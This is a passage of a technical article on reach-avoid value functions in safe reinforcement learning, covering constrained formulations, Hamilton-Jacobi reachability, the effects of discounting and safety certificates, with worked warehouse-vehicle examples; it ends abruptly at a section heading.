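# Reach-avoid value functions as certificates in safe reinforcement learning

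## The reach-avoid task and why ordinary reinforcement learning does not express it

A reach-avoid task asks an agent to reach a target without first entering a failure region. For example, a drone might have to land on a pad without touching a building, or a car might have to leave the motorway at a given exit without a collision. Control engineers analyse these tasks with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which uses a mathematical model of the system to compute the states from which success is possible. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports practical use of the traditional method on systems with at most six. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, can handle far larger systems and needs no model, but its standard goal is to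 maximize the average total reward, which is not the same as reaching the target safely. Reach-avoid value functions combine the two approaches. An agent learns them from experience, usually as neural networks, to estimate from which states, or with what probability, the task can succeed.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a driverless warehouse vehicle as its motivating example. The vehicle must reach a loading dock without hitting any workers, and it should use little battery on the way.

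The usual description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. At each time step the vehicle is in a state x (its position, speed and charge, and where the workers are). It takes an action a, such as braking or turning, and the world moves to a next state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Each step also produces a numerical reward r, which the agent should make large, or a numerical cost c, which it should keep small. The policy π is the rule that picks actions, and it may pick at random among several. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

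The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours quick routes. One can also read it as an assumption that the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

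The value function V(x) is the expected return from state x under a given policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may come next:

V(x) = expected value of [ r + γV(x′) ]

Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into a procedure. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate V(x) slightly towards r + γV(x′), which uses what it observed in that step. Suppose the vehicle estimates that the trip from here will take 10 units of battery. It drives one step, uses 1 unit, and now estimates that the rest of the trip will take 12. Without discounting, the better estimate for the old position is 13, so the error is 3, and a learning rate of 0.1 changes the estimate from 10 to 10.3. The agent can make this update before the trip ends and without knowing P.

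A value function does not by itself choose actions, so policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They run the policy, then make the actions that led to good returns more probable. Because raw returns are noisy, most current methods train two networks together, an actor (the policy) and a critic (a value function). The actor improves using the critic's temporal-difference error as feedback (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025). Much of the theory concerns tables with one entry per state, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence for tables transfers to neural networks. This pitfall matters a good deal for anything meant to certify safety.

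### The reach-avoid event and the minimum-cost problem

The target set contains the states the vehicle must reach, which are those where it stands at the dock. The failure set contains the states it must not enter before then, which are those where it touches a person. Let T be the first time step at which the state is in the target set. The reach-avoid event happens if T is finite and none of the states x₀, x₁, …, x_T is in the failure set. The reach-avoid probability of a policy π from a state x is the probability of this event when the vehicle starts at x and follows π.

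A vehicle fails the reach-avoid task if it hits someone before it arrives or if it never arrives. What happens after arrival does not matter. If a vehicle stays in its parking bay and avoids every collision, its avoidance probability is 1 but its reach-avoid probability is 0.

The full problem also accounts for the battery. The task is to find the policy with the least expected cumulative cost among all policies whose reach-avoid probability is at least p, say 0.9. Without this constraint, the lowest-cost policy would generally be to stand still. From some states, no policy can attain p, which may be the case for a vehicle that starts boxed in by a crowd. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of state differently. Where some policy can attain p, theirs must do so and minimize cost subject to that requirement. Everywhere else, it should maximize the reach-avoid probability.

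*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) poses the deterministic version, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The probability is then either 0 or 1, so p drops out, and the cost adds up only until arrival. The policy determines the arrival time, which already sets the problem apart from one with a fixed horizon.

### A weighted sum of rewards and penalties

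The simplest way to pose this problem to an ordinary algorithm is to reward arrival, penalise collisions, subtract the cost (here, battery use) multiplied by a weight w, and maximise the total. So and colleagues give a small example in which no weight produces the correct policy. An episode begins at A or B with equal probability. From A, the left action leads to a goal at cost 10 and the right action to another goal at cost 20. From B, left leads to a goal at cost 30 and right leads to a dead end at zero cost. The correct policy goes left from both, which always reaches a goal, at an average cost of 20. If the reward is 10 at the first goal and 20 at the other two, left has the higher total at A only if w is above 1, and at B only if w is below 2/3.

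The example depends on the unequal rewards. With a reward of 20 at all three goals, every positive weight below 2/3 gives the right policy. Someone who knew the best policy in advance could also construct rewards that single it out, as So and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that one normally does not know it.

Equal rewards are not enough when success is probabilistic. Suppose a vehicle must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and can take a direct route that uses 10 units of battery or a detour that uses 30. In one warehouse, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.85 and the detour with 0.95, so the vehicle prefers the detour only if the bonus for arrival exceeds 200. In a second warehouse, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.92, and the bonus must exceed 500. A bonus of 600 works for both. But in a third warehouse, where the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.99, the same bonus makes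 the vehicle take the detour and use 20 extra units, although the direct route already meets the requirement. The bonus determines how much battery the vehicle will use for a given increase in success probability, whereas the task requires a fixed minimum probability. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) makes the same objection to large penalties for dangerous states: the policy will in general avoid those states, but the probability of entering one remains unknown.

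### A limit on expected cost

The second encoding, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), keeps the reward separate from a safety cost. The policy must maximise the reward while keeping the expected sum of safety costs below a limit d. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this among the most popular formulations in the field. They explain that the safety cost has the same additive form as the reward, so existing methods apply to it unchanged.

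The algorithm usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the safety cost that it adjusts during training. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. λ rises in proportion to the excess when the measured cost is above the limit, and falls when the cost is below it, but never goes below zero. With a limit of 1, a measured cost of 3, a current λ of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the next λ is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.7. At any moment the objective is again a weighted sum of reward and cost, except that training finds the weight.

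The Lagrange multiplier reacts to a changing policy, so it can overshoot and oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole training process as a feedback loop and uses a controller from engineering to damp the oscillation. The classic and PID multiplier updates are special cases of its method. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that, with neural networks, the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that the final policy meets the limit on the mean, and a stable multiplier does not remove this problem.

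To fit the warehouse into a CMDP, one can make arrival the reward and limit both collisions and battery use, as Pan and colleagues and So and colleagues do in their comparison methods. The original problem minimises battery use, but the CMDP needs a limit on it, which somebody must choose. No policy can satisfy a limit that is too low, and a limit that is too high lets the policy waste battery. In the example with A and B, a limit of 20, the mean cost of the correct policy, produces a policy that goes right at A and reaches the goal in only two thirds of the episodes that start at B. Its expected reward is about 16.7, against 15 for the correct policy. (So and colleagues print 23.33, which leaves out the one-half chance of starting at B, but both figures are above 15.) With a limit of 25, the policy always reaches the goal but wastes 5 units.

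The collision side also has a problem. Suppose the safety cost is 1, undiscounted, for each time step the vehicle spends in danger, and consider two policies.

| Policy | Steps in danger | Mean cost, 1 per step | Probability of avoiding danger | Mean cost if the episode ends at the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 10 in one episode of ten, none in the others | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Spread | 1 in every episode | 1 | 0 | 1 |

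Both policies have a mean cost of 1, so any limit on mean cost allows both or neither. But the first policy avoids danger in nine of ten episodes, while the second enters it in every episode.

Several recent papers make the opposite criticism of the mean. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* describes a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times that limit. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise objects that an average lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. These papers propose constraining the worst episodes, which would rank the concentrated policy in the table below the spread one. A reach-avoid task reverses that ranking, because a single entry into the failure set is enough to fail the run. The right ranking depends on whether harm adds up, as it more or less does with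 radiation exposure but not with a collision with a person.

A limit on the mean number of unsafe steps can still enforce a probability of avoidance, but it can also exclude policies that meet the task's requirement. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.1 therefore ensures avoidance with probability at least 0.9. It also rules out the concentrated policy, which achieves avoidance with probability 0.9 but has ten times the permitted mean. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the cumulative constraint a more lenient form of the probabilistic one, which seems to contradict this, but which constraint is more lenient depends on the limit. A limit of 1 allows the spread policy, while a limit of 0.1 is stricter than the task requires.

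It also matters what a stated probability refers to. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy it selects for execution meets the limit on expected cost. The paper states that this is not a guarantee about each individual trajectory.

### How much of the problem better bookkeeping solves

The fix in the last column of the table predates most of this literature. Geibel and Wysotzki end the episode when the agent enters an error state, assign a cost of 1 once, and do not discount. The total cost of an episode is then 1 or 0, so its expected value equals the probability of entering an error state. The same method works for arrival. If the vehicle earns a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, and the episode ends there or at the first collision, the expected undiscounted return is the reach-avoid probability.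 Geibel and Wysotzki also credit Fulkerson, Littman and Keim (1998) with sketching the search for a least-cost plan under a constraint on the probability of reaching a goal.

The minimum-cost problem can be posed as a CMDP for a single starting state and undiscounted sums. The claim in Pan et al. and So et al. that it cannot is therefore too strong if taken literally. Their claim does hold for the CMDPs that both papers use for comparison, which have discounted sums and a single budget for the average over starting states.

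The repaired version is still hard to learn from. The reward is zero until the last step of a successful run, so an agent that has never reached the target has no reward to learn from. Without a discount factor, the Bellman update also loses its usual guarantee of converging to a unique solution. And the average over starting states can be high even when some states have a lower chance of success. If half the starts succeed with probability 0.99 and half with 0.81, the average is 0.90, but the requirement of Pan and colleagues applies to each state separately and fails for the second half.

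Instead of learning a value function, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, directly constrain the probability that a whole trajectory stays in a safe set. They compute the policy gradient from sampled episodes, each classed as safe or unsafe as a whole. Under their assumptions, the violation during training stays, with high probability, below the bias of the estimates plus a term that vanishes as the number of episodes grows. This is a serious alternative when only one distribution of starting states matters. However, it yields a single number for the policy, which cannot show whether the vehicle's current state is a promising one.

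### What a certificate is

A function that gives such an answer for every state, with proof, is a certificate. If it meets stated conditions at every relevant state, the policy has the property in question. For example, suppose we divide the warehouse floor into cells and ignore the workers and all randomness. We write 0 in the dock's cell and positive whole numbers in some of the others, but leave any cell that contains a shelf blank. Suppose also that from every cell with a positive number, the policy moves the vehicle to a cell with a smaller number. Then a vehicle that starts on a cell marked 12 reaches the dock in at most 12 steps and hits no shelf. We can prove this without simulating any trips, because comparing each positive number with the number in the next cell is a local check that, repeated for every such cell, proves a property of whole trajectories.

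Control theory has several families of such functions, including Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down, and barrier functions, which prove that it stays within safe bounds. For random systems, the useful guarantee is a probability. Pan and colleagues define a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds the policy's true reach-avoid probability. If its value at the starting state is at least the required probability p, the policy meets the requirement from there. A function that is 0 everywhere fits this definition but is useless, so it matters how close a construction comes to the true probability. The constructions of interest here solve Bellman equations that use maxima and minima in place of sums.

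Researchers use these functions in training in three ways. As a constraint signal, the value enters the policy update and discourages actions that save battery but lower the chance of success. As a feasibility test, it separates the states from which the requirement can be met, where saving battery makes sense, from the rest. As a surrogate objective, training improves the value directly in place of the reach-avoid probability, which the algorithm cannot compute. Pan and colleagues combine all three uses in one algorithm.

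Training produces a learned value, a network that satisfies the equation approximately, and mostly at states the agent has visited. It becomes a certificate only after someone has checked the conditions. The effect of an error also depends on how the value is used. A surrogate objective can be wrong by a constant factor and still move the policy in the right direction. In a feasibility test, the same error shifts the boundary of the feasible set, and the vehicle starts conserving battery in places where it has not yet secured a way to the dock.

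## Value functions for reaching and avoiding, and what discounting does to them

The numbered cells on the warehouse floor proved something about whole trips because each number was tied to the number in the next cell. Reach-avoid value functions have the same local structure, but they use signed margins in place of step counts, so one function can cover both the dock and the obstacles. The simplest case is a deterministic system. (When the outcome is random, success has a probability, and the sign of a margin no longer describes it.)

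### The avoid value and the reach-avoid equation

The failure margin g is positive only in the failure set. If the warehouse vehicle must keep half a metre from people and shelves, g could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest one. A trajectory avoids failure if even its largest g is not positive, and the avoid value is the lowest such maximum that any sequence of actions can achieve. The largest g occurs either now or later, so the avoid value satisfies

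V(x) = max{ g(x), min over a of V(x′) }

Suppose the vehicle is 3 metres from a shelf, needs 4 metres to stop and has no room to turn. Its current margin is −2.5, but its avoid value is positive because every sequence of actions takes it into the failure set.

To add a target, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give each trajectory a score. At every step t they take the larger of two numbers, the current target margin ℓ and the largest failure margin met so far. The score is the smallest result over all steps:

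min over t of max{ ℓ(x_t), max over k ≤ t of g(x_k) }

Here is one run, in which the vehicle reaches the dock at step 3 and has an accident at step 4.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin ℓ | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Failure margin g | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | 0.4 |
| Largest g so far | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Larger of ℓ and largest g so far | 5 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |

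The score is −0.5, so the run counts as a success. The score comes from step 1, where the vehicle passed 1 metre from a worker. If it had passed at 0.2 metres, g would have been 0.3 at that step, every later result would have been at least 0.3, and the score would have been positive.

The reach-avoid value V(x) is the lowest score that any sequence of actions can achieve. Its Bellman equation follows from separating step 0 from the rest. Step 0 contributes max{ℓ(x), g(x)}. In all later steps g(x) is part of the running maximum, so the best they can contribute is the larger of g(x) and the best next value. The value is the smaller of these two contributions, and since g(x) appears in both, it can move outside:

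V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ ℓ(x), min over a of V(x′) } }

The inner minimum is a choice between counting the present state as the arrival and continuing. The outer maximum overrides that choice if the present state is a failure. Applying the equation backwards through the table gives −1 at step 3, whatever happens at step 4, then −1 at step 2 and −0.5 at steps 1 and 0. The accident does not affect these values because it happens after the vehicle has arrived.

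A negative value therefore means that some sequence of actions reaches the target without an earlier failure. Papers differ on whether a value of 0 counts as success, and Hsu and colleagues count it. Counting only negative values as success is safer. A vehicle that halves its distance to the edge of the dock at every step never arrives, but its target margin approaches 0, so its value is 0.

The size of the value matters too, because a policy that minimises it also tends to stay away from obstacles. Hsu and colleagues compared the reach-avoid value with an ordinary discounted sum on a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer sideways, past three obstacles to a target box. The sum included −1 for entering the target and a penalty for entering the failure set. It produced a decent policy with a penalty of 1 but not 0.1, and even with 1 the trajectories often passed close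 to the obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the policies trained on the sum failed to get round them from the central region, while the reach-avoid policy failed only near the upper boundary of the reachable states. The comparison is not quite even, since the sum used a discount factor of 0.95 and the reach-avoid value used 0.9999. At 0.95, the −1 for reaching a target 100 steps away shrinks to less than 1% of its original size.

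### Why "can reach" and "can stay safe" do not combine

Hsu and colleagues explain that the states from which the vehicle can reach the dock safely can't be found by separately computing the states from which it can reach the dock and the states from which it can stay safe forever, then taking their overlap. The overlap can include states from which the vehicle can't reach the dock safely and miss some from which it can.

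If workers are standing across the only aisle to the dock, the vehicle can reach the dock by driving through them or avoid hurting anyone by staying where it is. It cannot do both, so the state is outside the reach-avoid set. If the vehicle is instead rolling towards the dock too fast to stop before the wall behind it, it cannot stay safe forever, but it passes through the target set before it hits the wall, so the state is inside the reach-avoid set. The larger of a separate reach value and a separate avoid value is negative in the first case and positive in the second, which is the wrong sign in both.

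Some tasks need a prohibition that ends on arrival, even though the wall example makes this look like a loophole. Hsu and colleagues mention an autonomous car that must not enter an intersection before it has reached a position where crossing traffic can see it. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that constrained reinforcement learning can only find needlessly cautious policies for such tasks, because it enforces its constraints at all times. If safety after arrival matters, the designer can restrict the target set to states where the vehicle is stationary, or use a value function that requires lasting safety.

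### Without a discount factor, false solutions appear

Value iteration starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the update is a contraction, value iteration converges to the same solution from any guess. Taking maxima and minima never increases the largest difference between two value functions but can leave it unchanged, so these operations alone do not make the update a contraction.

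*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses constant functions to show that the undiscounted equation can have more than one solution. Applied to the avoid equation, the argument shows that any constant above the highest possible failure margin is a solution. If the failure margin g never exceeds 0.5 and V is 10 everywhere, then max{g, V} is also 10 everywhere, so the equation holds even though this V classifies every state as unsafe. Value iteration therefore needs a particular starting function to reach the right answer.

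For reaching, false solutions can err in the other direction. If a vehicle is locked in a parking bay with ℓ = 1 and g = −1, its only next state is the bay itself. The equation becomes V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, and every number from −1 to 1 solves it. The true value is 1, because the vehicle never reaches the target. With V = −1, the bay counts as successful only because its next state, which is also the bay, counts as successful, and value iteration that starts at −1 stays there.

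Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the undiscounted equation for avoidance and work out what all its solutions look like. They replace the margin with a signal i(x) that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. Their function b(x, a) is 1 if failure is inevitable after action a, and 0 if the system can still stay safe forever:

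b(x, a) = i(x) + (1 − i(x)) · min over a′ of b(x′, a′)

In words, an action is unsafe if the present state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The spurious solution sets b to 1 everywhere. Their theorem describes all the other solutions for deterministic dynamics and a finite set of actions. Let C be the set of states in which at least one action has b = 0. A policy that uses only such actions keeps the system in C and out of the failure set forever. No state outside C can reach C, given that a crash ends the run.

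C can omit some safe states. For example, if a warehouse has two rooms with no door between them, one solution marks the entire second room unsafe because no state there leads to a state marked safe. But C must include every state from which the vehicle could drive safely into C. Every exact solution is therefore safe to act on, even if it marks some safe states unsafe.

To keep their network away from the spurious solution, Castellano and colleagues add states they know to be safe to the training data. They then retrain until the network reproduces the labels that the equation assigns to all the collected transitions. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, this approach gave better results than a well-known discounted method. However, the retraining checks the equation only on the collected data, and the theorem needs it to hold at every state. The theorem also has no counterpart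 for reaching, since in the parking bay example a false solution wrongly indicates that the bay will be reached.

### Three ways to discount, tried on one corridor

Most methods instead add a discount factor γ, which makes the update a contraction with factor γ. This also changes the solution, in a way that depends on where γ enters the equation.

The differences appear even in a corridor where a vehicle moves one cell per step and cannot stop or turn. After n steps the vehicle reaches the end, which holds either an obstacle or the target. All margins are −1 or +1, and γ is 0.99. Without discounting, the value in every cell is +1 if the end holds an obstacle and −1 if it holds the target.

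**The averaged avoid equation.** Fisac and colleagues introduced this form in 2019, in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ max{ g(x), min over a of V(x′) }

Here 1 − γ is again the chance that the episode ends at this step, in which case only the present margin counts. In a corridor that ends at an obstacle, the value is 1 at the obstacle, and with γ = 0.99 each step back multiplies the value's distance from −1 by 0.99. The value n steps away is therefore −1 + 2γⁿ. This is 0.010 at n = 68, which correctly indicates a crash, but −0.0003 at n = 69. States 69 or more steps away, or about 1.4 seconds with control steps of 0.02 seconds, are therefore wrongly classified as safe even though the crash is certain.

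Any error from discounting makes a state look safer than it is. The true avoid value is the maximum margin over the whole run, so the present margin g(x) can never exceed it, and averaging g(x) in can only lower the value or leave it unchanged. Castellano and colleagues object to discounted safety values on related grounds. Practitioners often compensate with a stricter threshold, but the system may be unable to stay in a set that is only approximately right.

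**The averaged reach-avoid equation.** Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to the full task:

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ max{ g(x), min{ ℓ(x), min over a of V(x′) } }

If the target is at the end of the corridor, the value n steps away is 1 − 2γⁿ. It is −0.010 at n = 68 and 0.0003 at n = 69, so the equation rejects every state from which the vehicle needs 69 steps or more. The averaged avoid equation gives the same numbers with the signs reversed, but here the error is on the cautious side. Hsu and colleagues average in max{ℓ(x), g(x)}, the score of a run that ends now. The true value is never higher than this score, because the vehicle may also continue and arrive later, so averaging can only raise the value, towards "failure".

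Their theorem shows that, for every γ below 1, the states certified by the discounted value form a subset of the true reach-avoid set. The set for a larger γ contains the set for any smaller γ, and the sets approach the true one as γ tends to 1. This convergence assumes that the true set has an interior and that the undiscounted value is nowhere locally constant where it equals zero. These results apply to the exact solution, and the networks they trained on the equation predicted success in some states where the policy failed.

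How much of the true set is lost depends on the scale of the margins as well as on γ. At γ = 0.99, if ℓ is only −0.1 in the target but still +1 elsewhere, the value becomes 1 − 1.1γⁿ and the equation rejects states 10 or more steps from the target. With margins of ±1, the limit rises from 69 steps at γ = 0.99 to 693 at γ = 0.999 and 6,932 at γ = 0.9999. But a larger γ weakens the contraction, so reducing an error to 1% of its initial size takes 459 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

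Hsu and colleagues found that training became extremely slow, and the network did not learn the value well, when γ started as high as 0.99. In their harder problems they started at 0.8 and halved 1 − γ at regular intervals. With this schedule, the region accepted by the exact value on the corridor grows outwards from the target during training, extending 3 steps at γ = 0.8, 6 at γ = 0.9 and 13 at γ = 0.95.

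**Discounting only the next value.** Akametalu and colleagues rejected a seemingly simpler method for reachability, multiplying each future margin by a power of γ. Discounting should make a late margin less likely to determine the minimum over time, but multiplying a positive margin by γᵗ makes it smaller and so more likely to determine the minimum. They instead subtract an upper bound L from all margins so that none is positive, discount the result, and add L back. With L = 1, this gives 1 − 2γⁿ in the corridor that leads to the target, the same as the averaged reach-avoid equation.

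Li and colleagues discount the next value directly, without a shift:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ ℓ(x), γ min over a of V(x′) } }

(Their version also includes a disturbance that works against the vehicle, so the minimum over actions contains a maximum over disturbances.) In the corridor that leads to the target, the value is −γⁿ, which is negative at any distance because γⁿ is positive.

| Steps to the end | Averaged avoid, obstacle ahead (should be positive) | Averaged reach-avoid, target ahead (should be negative) | Discounted next value, target ahead (should be negative) |
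|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.809 | −0.809 | −0.904 |
| 68 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.505 |
| 69 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.500 |
| 200 | −0.732 | 0.732 | −0.134 |
| 500 | −0.987 | 0.987 | −0.0066 |

Li and colleagues prove that, for every γ between 0 and 1, the value is negative exactly on the reach-avoid set, so γ does not need to be raised during training. Their statement includes γ = 0, but the result fails there because the value then depends only on the current state. They also prove that the update is a contraction.

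The problem that Akametalu and colleagues foresaw remains, though. A vehicle locked in the parking bay now satisfies V = max{−1, min{1, γV}}, whose only solution is 0. The false solutions have disappeared, but a vehicle that never arrives has a value of 0, not 1. A vehicle 500 steps from the target has a value of −0.0066, which is barely different. A network error of 0.01 can therefore misclassify any state that is 459 or more steps from the target. Li and colleagues saw signs of this even without a network. When they solved a two-dimensional problem on a grid with several discount factors, the resulting sets differed somewhat, although in theory they are identical. They suggest that high powers of a small γ are hard to tell from zero.

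### What the exact discounted value proves, and how fragile it is

Discounting also ensures progress toward the target, which the undiscounted value does not. Suppose the vehicle in the corridor can stop and reverse. The undiscounted value is then −1 in every cell, so it does not distinguish driving on from standing still. When the equation discounts the next value, if V(x) is negative and x is not yet in the target, then g(x) must be negative and the best next state must have a value of at most V(x)/γ. At γ = 0.99, the value therefore becomes at least 1% more negative with every step. It cannot fall below the lowest margin, so the vehicle must arrive in finite time. If the lowest margin is −1, a value of −0.0066 allows about 500 steps. The averaged reach-avoid equation implies the same inequality, which serves the same purpose as the falling numbers on the warehouse floor. An exact solution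 of either equation is therefore a certificate for the policy that always picks the best next value.

The argument uses values close to zero, which are the hardest to learn. Li and colleagues prove that their value function is Lipschitz continuous when γ times L_f is below 1, where L_f bounds how much the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change of state can change the value only by a proportionally small amount. This helps somewhat, because networks tend to approximate such functions more easily. For the carts in their experiments, L_f is about 1.01, so the condition just holds at γ = 0.99 and fails at 0.999. Raising γ to make distant states easier to distinguish can therefore remove the Lipschitz guarantee.

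Their other measure is to make the value deliberately pessimistic by adding a small constant δ at every update (in the present sign convention). They prove that this raises the exact solution by at least δ and at most δ/(1 − γ), so the accepted set can only shrink, and it can shrink a lot. With δ = 0.01, the corridor value becomes 1 − 1.99γⁿ, which turns positive at n = 69. This version has the same limit as the averaged equation, so it loses the advantage of an exact set.

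Li and colleagues tried δ = 0, 0.01 and 0.05 on a problem with three carts and six state variables, using margins other than ±1. The first cart must reach a target zone while keeping its distance from the other two. They drew 1,000 starting states from each learned set and simulated each one for up to 1,000 steps.

| Constant δ | Runs that reached the target safely, of 1,000 | Size of the learned set relative to δ = 0 |
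|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 82.5% |

Even the most conservative network was wrong about 8.7% of the states it predicted would succeed. The three networks also trained for different numbers of epochs, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to δ. The simulations chose the disturbance using the learned value function, and a stronger adversary might have caused more failures.

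Discounting the next value works less well for endless avoidance alone. Setting ℓ to 1 everywhere removes the target from the equation. The value is then γⁿ in a corridor that ends at an obstacle, and 0 for a vehicle that can stay safe forever. Li and colleagues prove that the value is 0 exactly on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can satisfy its constraints forever, and positive everywhere else. Because all safe states have the value 0, a safe vehicle with 5 metres of clearance has the same value as one with 5 centimetres, and any positive error makes a safe state look unsafe. A small tolerance does not solve this. If the user accepts all values below 0.01, the accepted set includes states from which a crash in 459 steps is certain. When Li and colleagues tested a learned viability kernel, the system stayed within the constraints for 600 steps from 79.2% of 1,000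 sampled states.

### The 2026 work on exact reachable sets

Two papers from Delft University of Technology extend sign-preserving discounting to continuous time. They deal mainly with reaching a target and leave the combined reach-avoid task to future work.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the target margin at time r by e^(−βr), where β is the discount rate, and take the lowest result over all times and controls. They start from a discounted value function that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2021 together with its Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and supply the Bellman equation that had been missing. Over a time step σ, the update compares the lowest discounted margin within the step with e^(−βσ) times the value at its end. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that

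- the negative values mark exactly the states from which the system can reach the target;
- the update is a contraction with factor e^(−βσ), so it has a single solution;
- this solution is also the unique solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation;
- versions with discrete time and controls converge to it as the discretisation becomes finer.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum over time with an exponentially discounted total of running costs. The running cost is zero outside the target and can be made negative inside it, so the lowest achievable total is negative if the system can enter the target and exactly 0 if it cannot. They prove that this holds with discounting and over an infinite horizon, that the update is a contraction, and that the discrete solutions converge to the continuous one as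 the step shrinks.

Apart from the sign, this is an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. The earlier objection that such sums trade one aim against another does not apply here, because reaching is the only aim. A penalty for failure would bring the problem back. In discrete time, one could instead end the run at a failure, with zero reward from then on. The sign would still be correct for reach-avoid, but a crash and an endless wait would both have the value 0.

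Li and colleagues had already combined a contraction with an exact reachable set in discrete time in 2022, including obstacles and disturbances, though both papers present the combination as new. The two papers add a proven match with a continuous-time Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Established grid methods can solve this equation in low dimensions, and the solution can be used to check a learned value.

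Solanki and colleagues made such a check on a double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. On a 201 by 201 grid of states, the learned value differed from the reference by 0.0215 on average and by 0.1006 at most. They also compared two grid solutions to see whether the new formulation reproduces the standard reachable set. They could not extract the set's boundary directly, because the value is 0 everywhere outside the set, so they took the boundary from the standard method and confirmed that all values inside it were negative. A network with an average error of 0.02 could not reliably show the same boundary, because the values next to it are arbitrarily close to zero.

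El-Hajj and colleagues also report small errors on the double integrator, but the controller can reach the target from everywhere in that test, so there was no boundary to compare. (They used β = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, which give a discount factor of 0.905. The paper prints 0.9512, which is the factor for steps of 0.05 seconds.) Their second test was a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a disc. The boundary of the learned unsafe set matched an undiscounted reference well.

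This is encouraging, but the test is an easy case for discounting. With the listed settings, the car moves at speed 1 with a turning radius of 1, and the disc has a radius of 0.5. A car heading straight for the centre can turn away if it is more than about 1.1 from the centre, so a car that cannot escape hits the disc within roughly a second, over which the discount factor is 0.37. The test does not include the long delays at which −γⁿ becomes too small for a network to distinguish from zero.

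El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether training a network on their equation converges. Each round of training applies the Bellman update and then fits a network to the result. The update alone is a contraction, but the update followed by the fitting step need not be.

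## Certificates for the probability of success

When actions have random results, the sign of an averaged margin can be misleading. Suppose the warehouse vehicle approaches a blind corner and hits a worker in 40% of runs. Let the worst failure margin of a run be +1 if the vehicle hits someone and −1 otherwise. The expected worst margin is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In a deterministic system, a negative avoid value meant that the vehicle could stay safe, but here the value is negative even though the vehicle hits a worker in 40% of runs.

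With margins of ±1, the average turns positive only when a crash is more likely than not. Other margins change that threshold. If a crash has a margin of 0.1 and a safe run has a worst margin of −3, the average stays negative until the crash probability exceeds 96.8%. The designer chose the margins to measure distances, but they also determine how much risk counts as safe.

A function that is 1 for success and 0 for everything else does not have this problem, because its average is a probability.

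### An equation for the discounted probability

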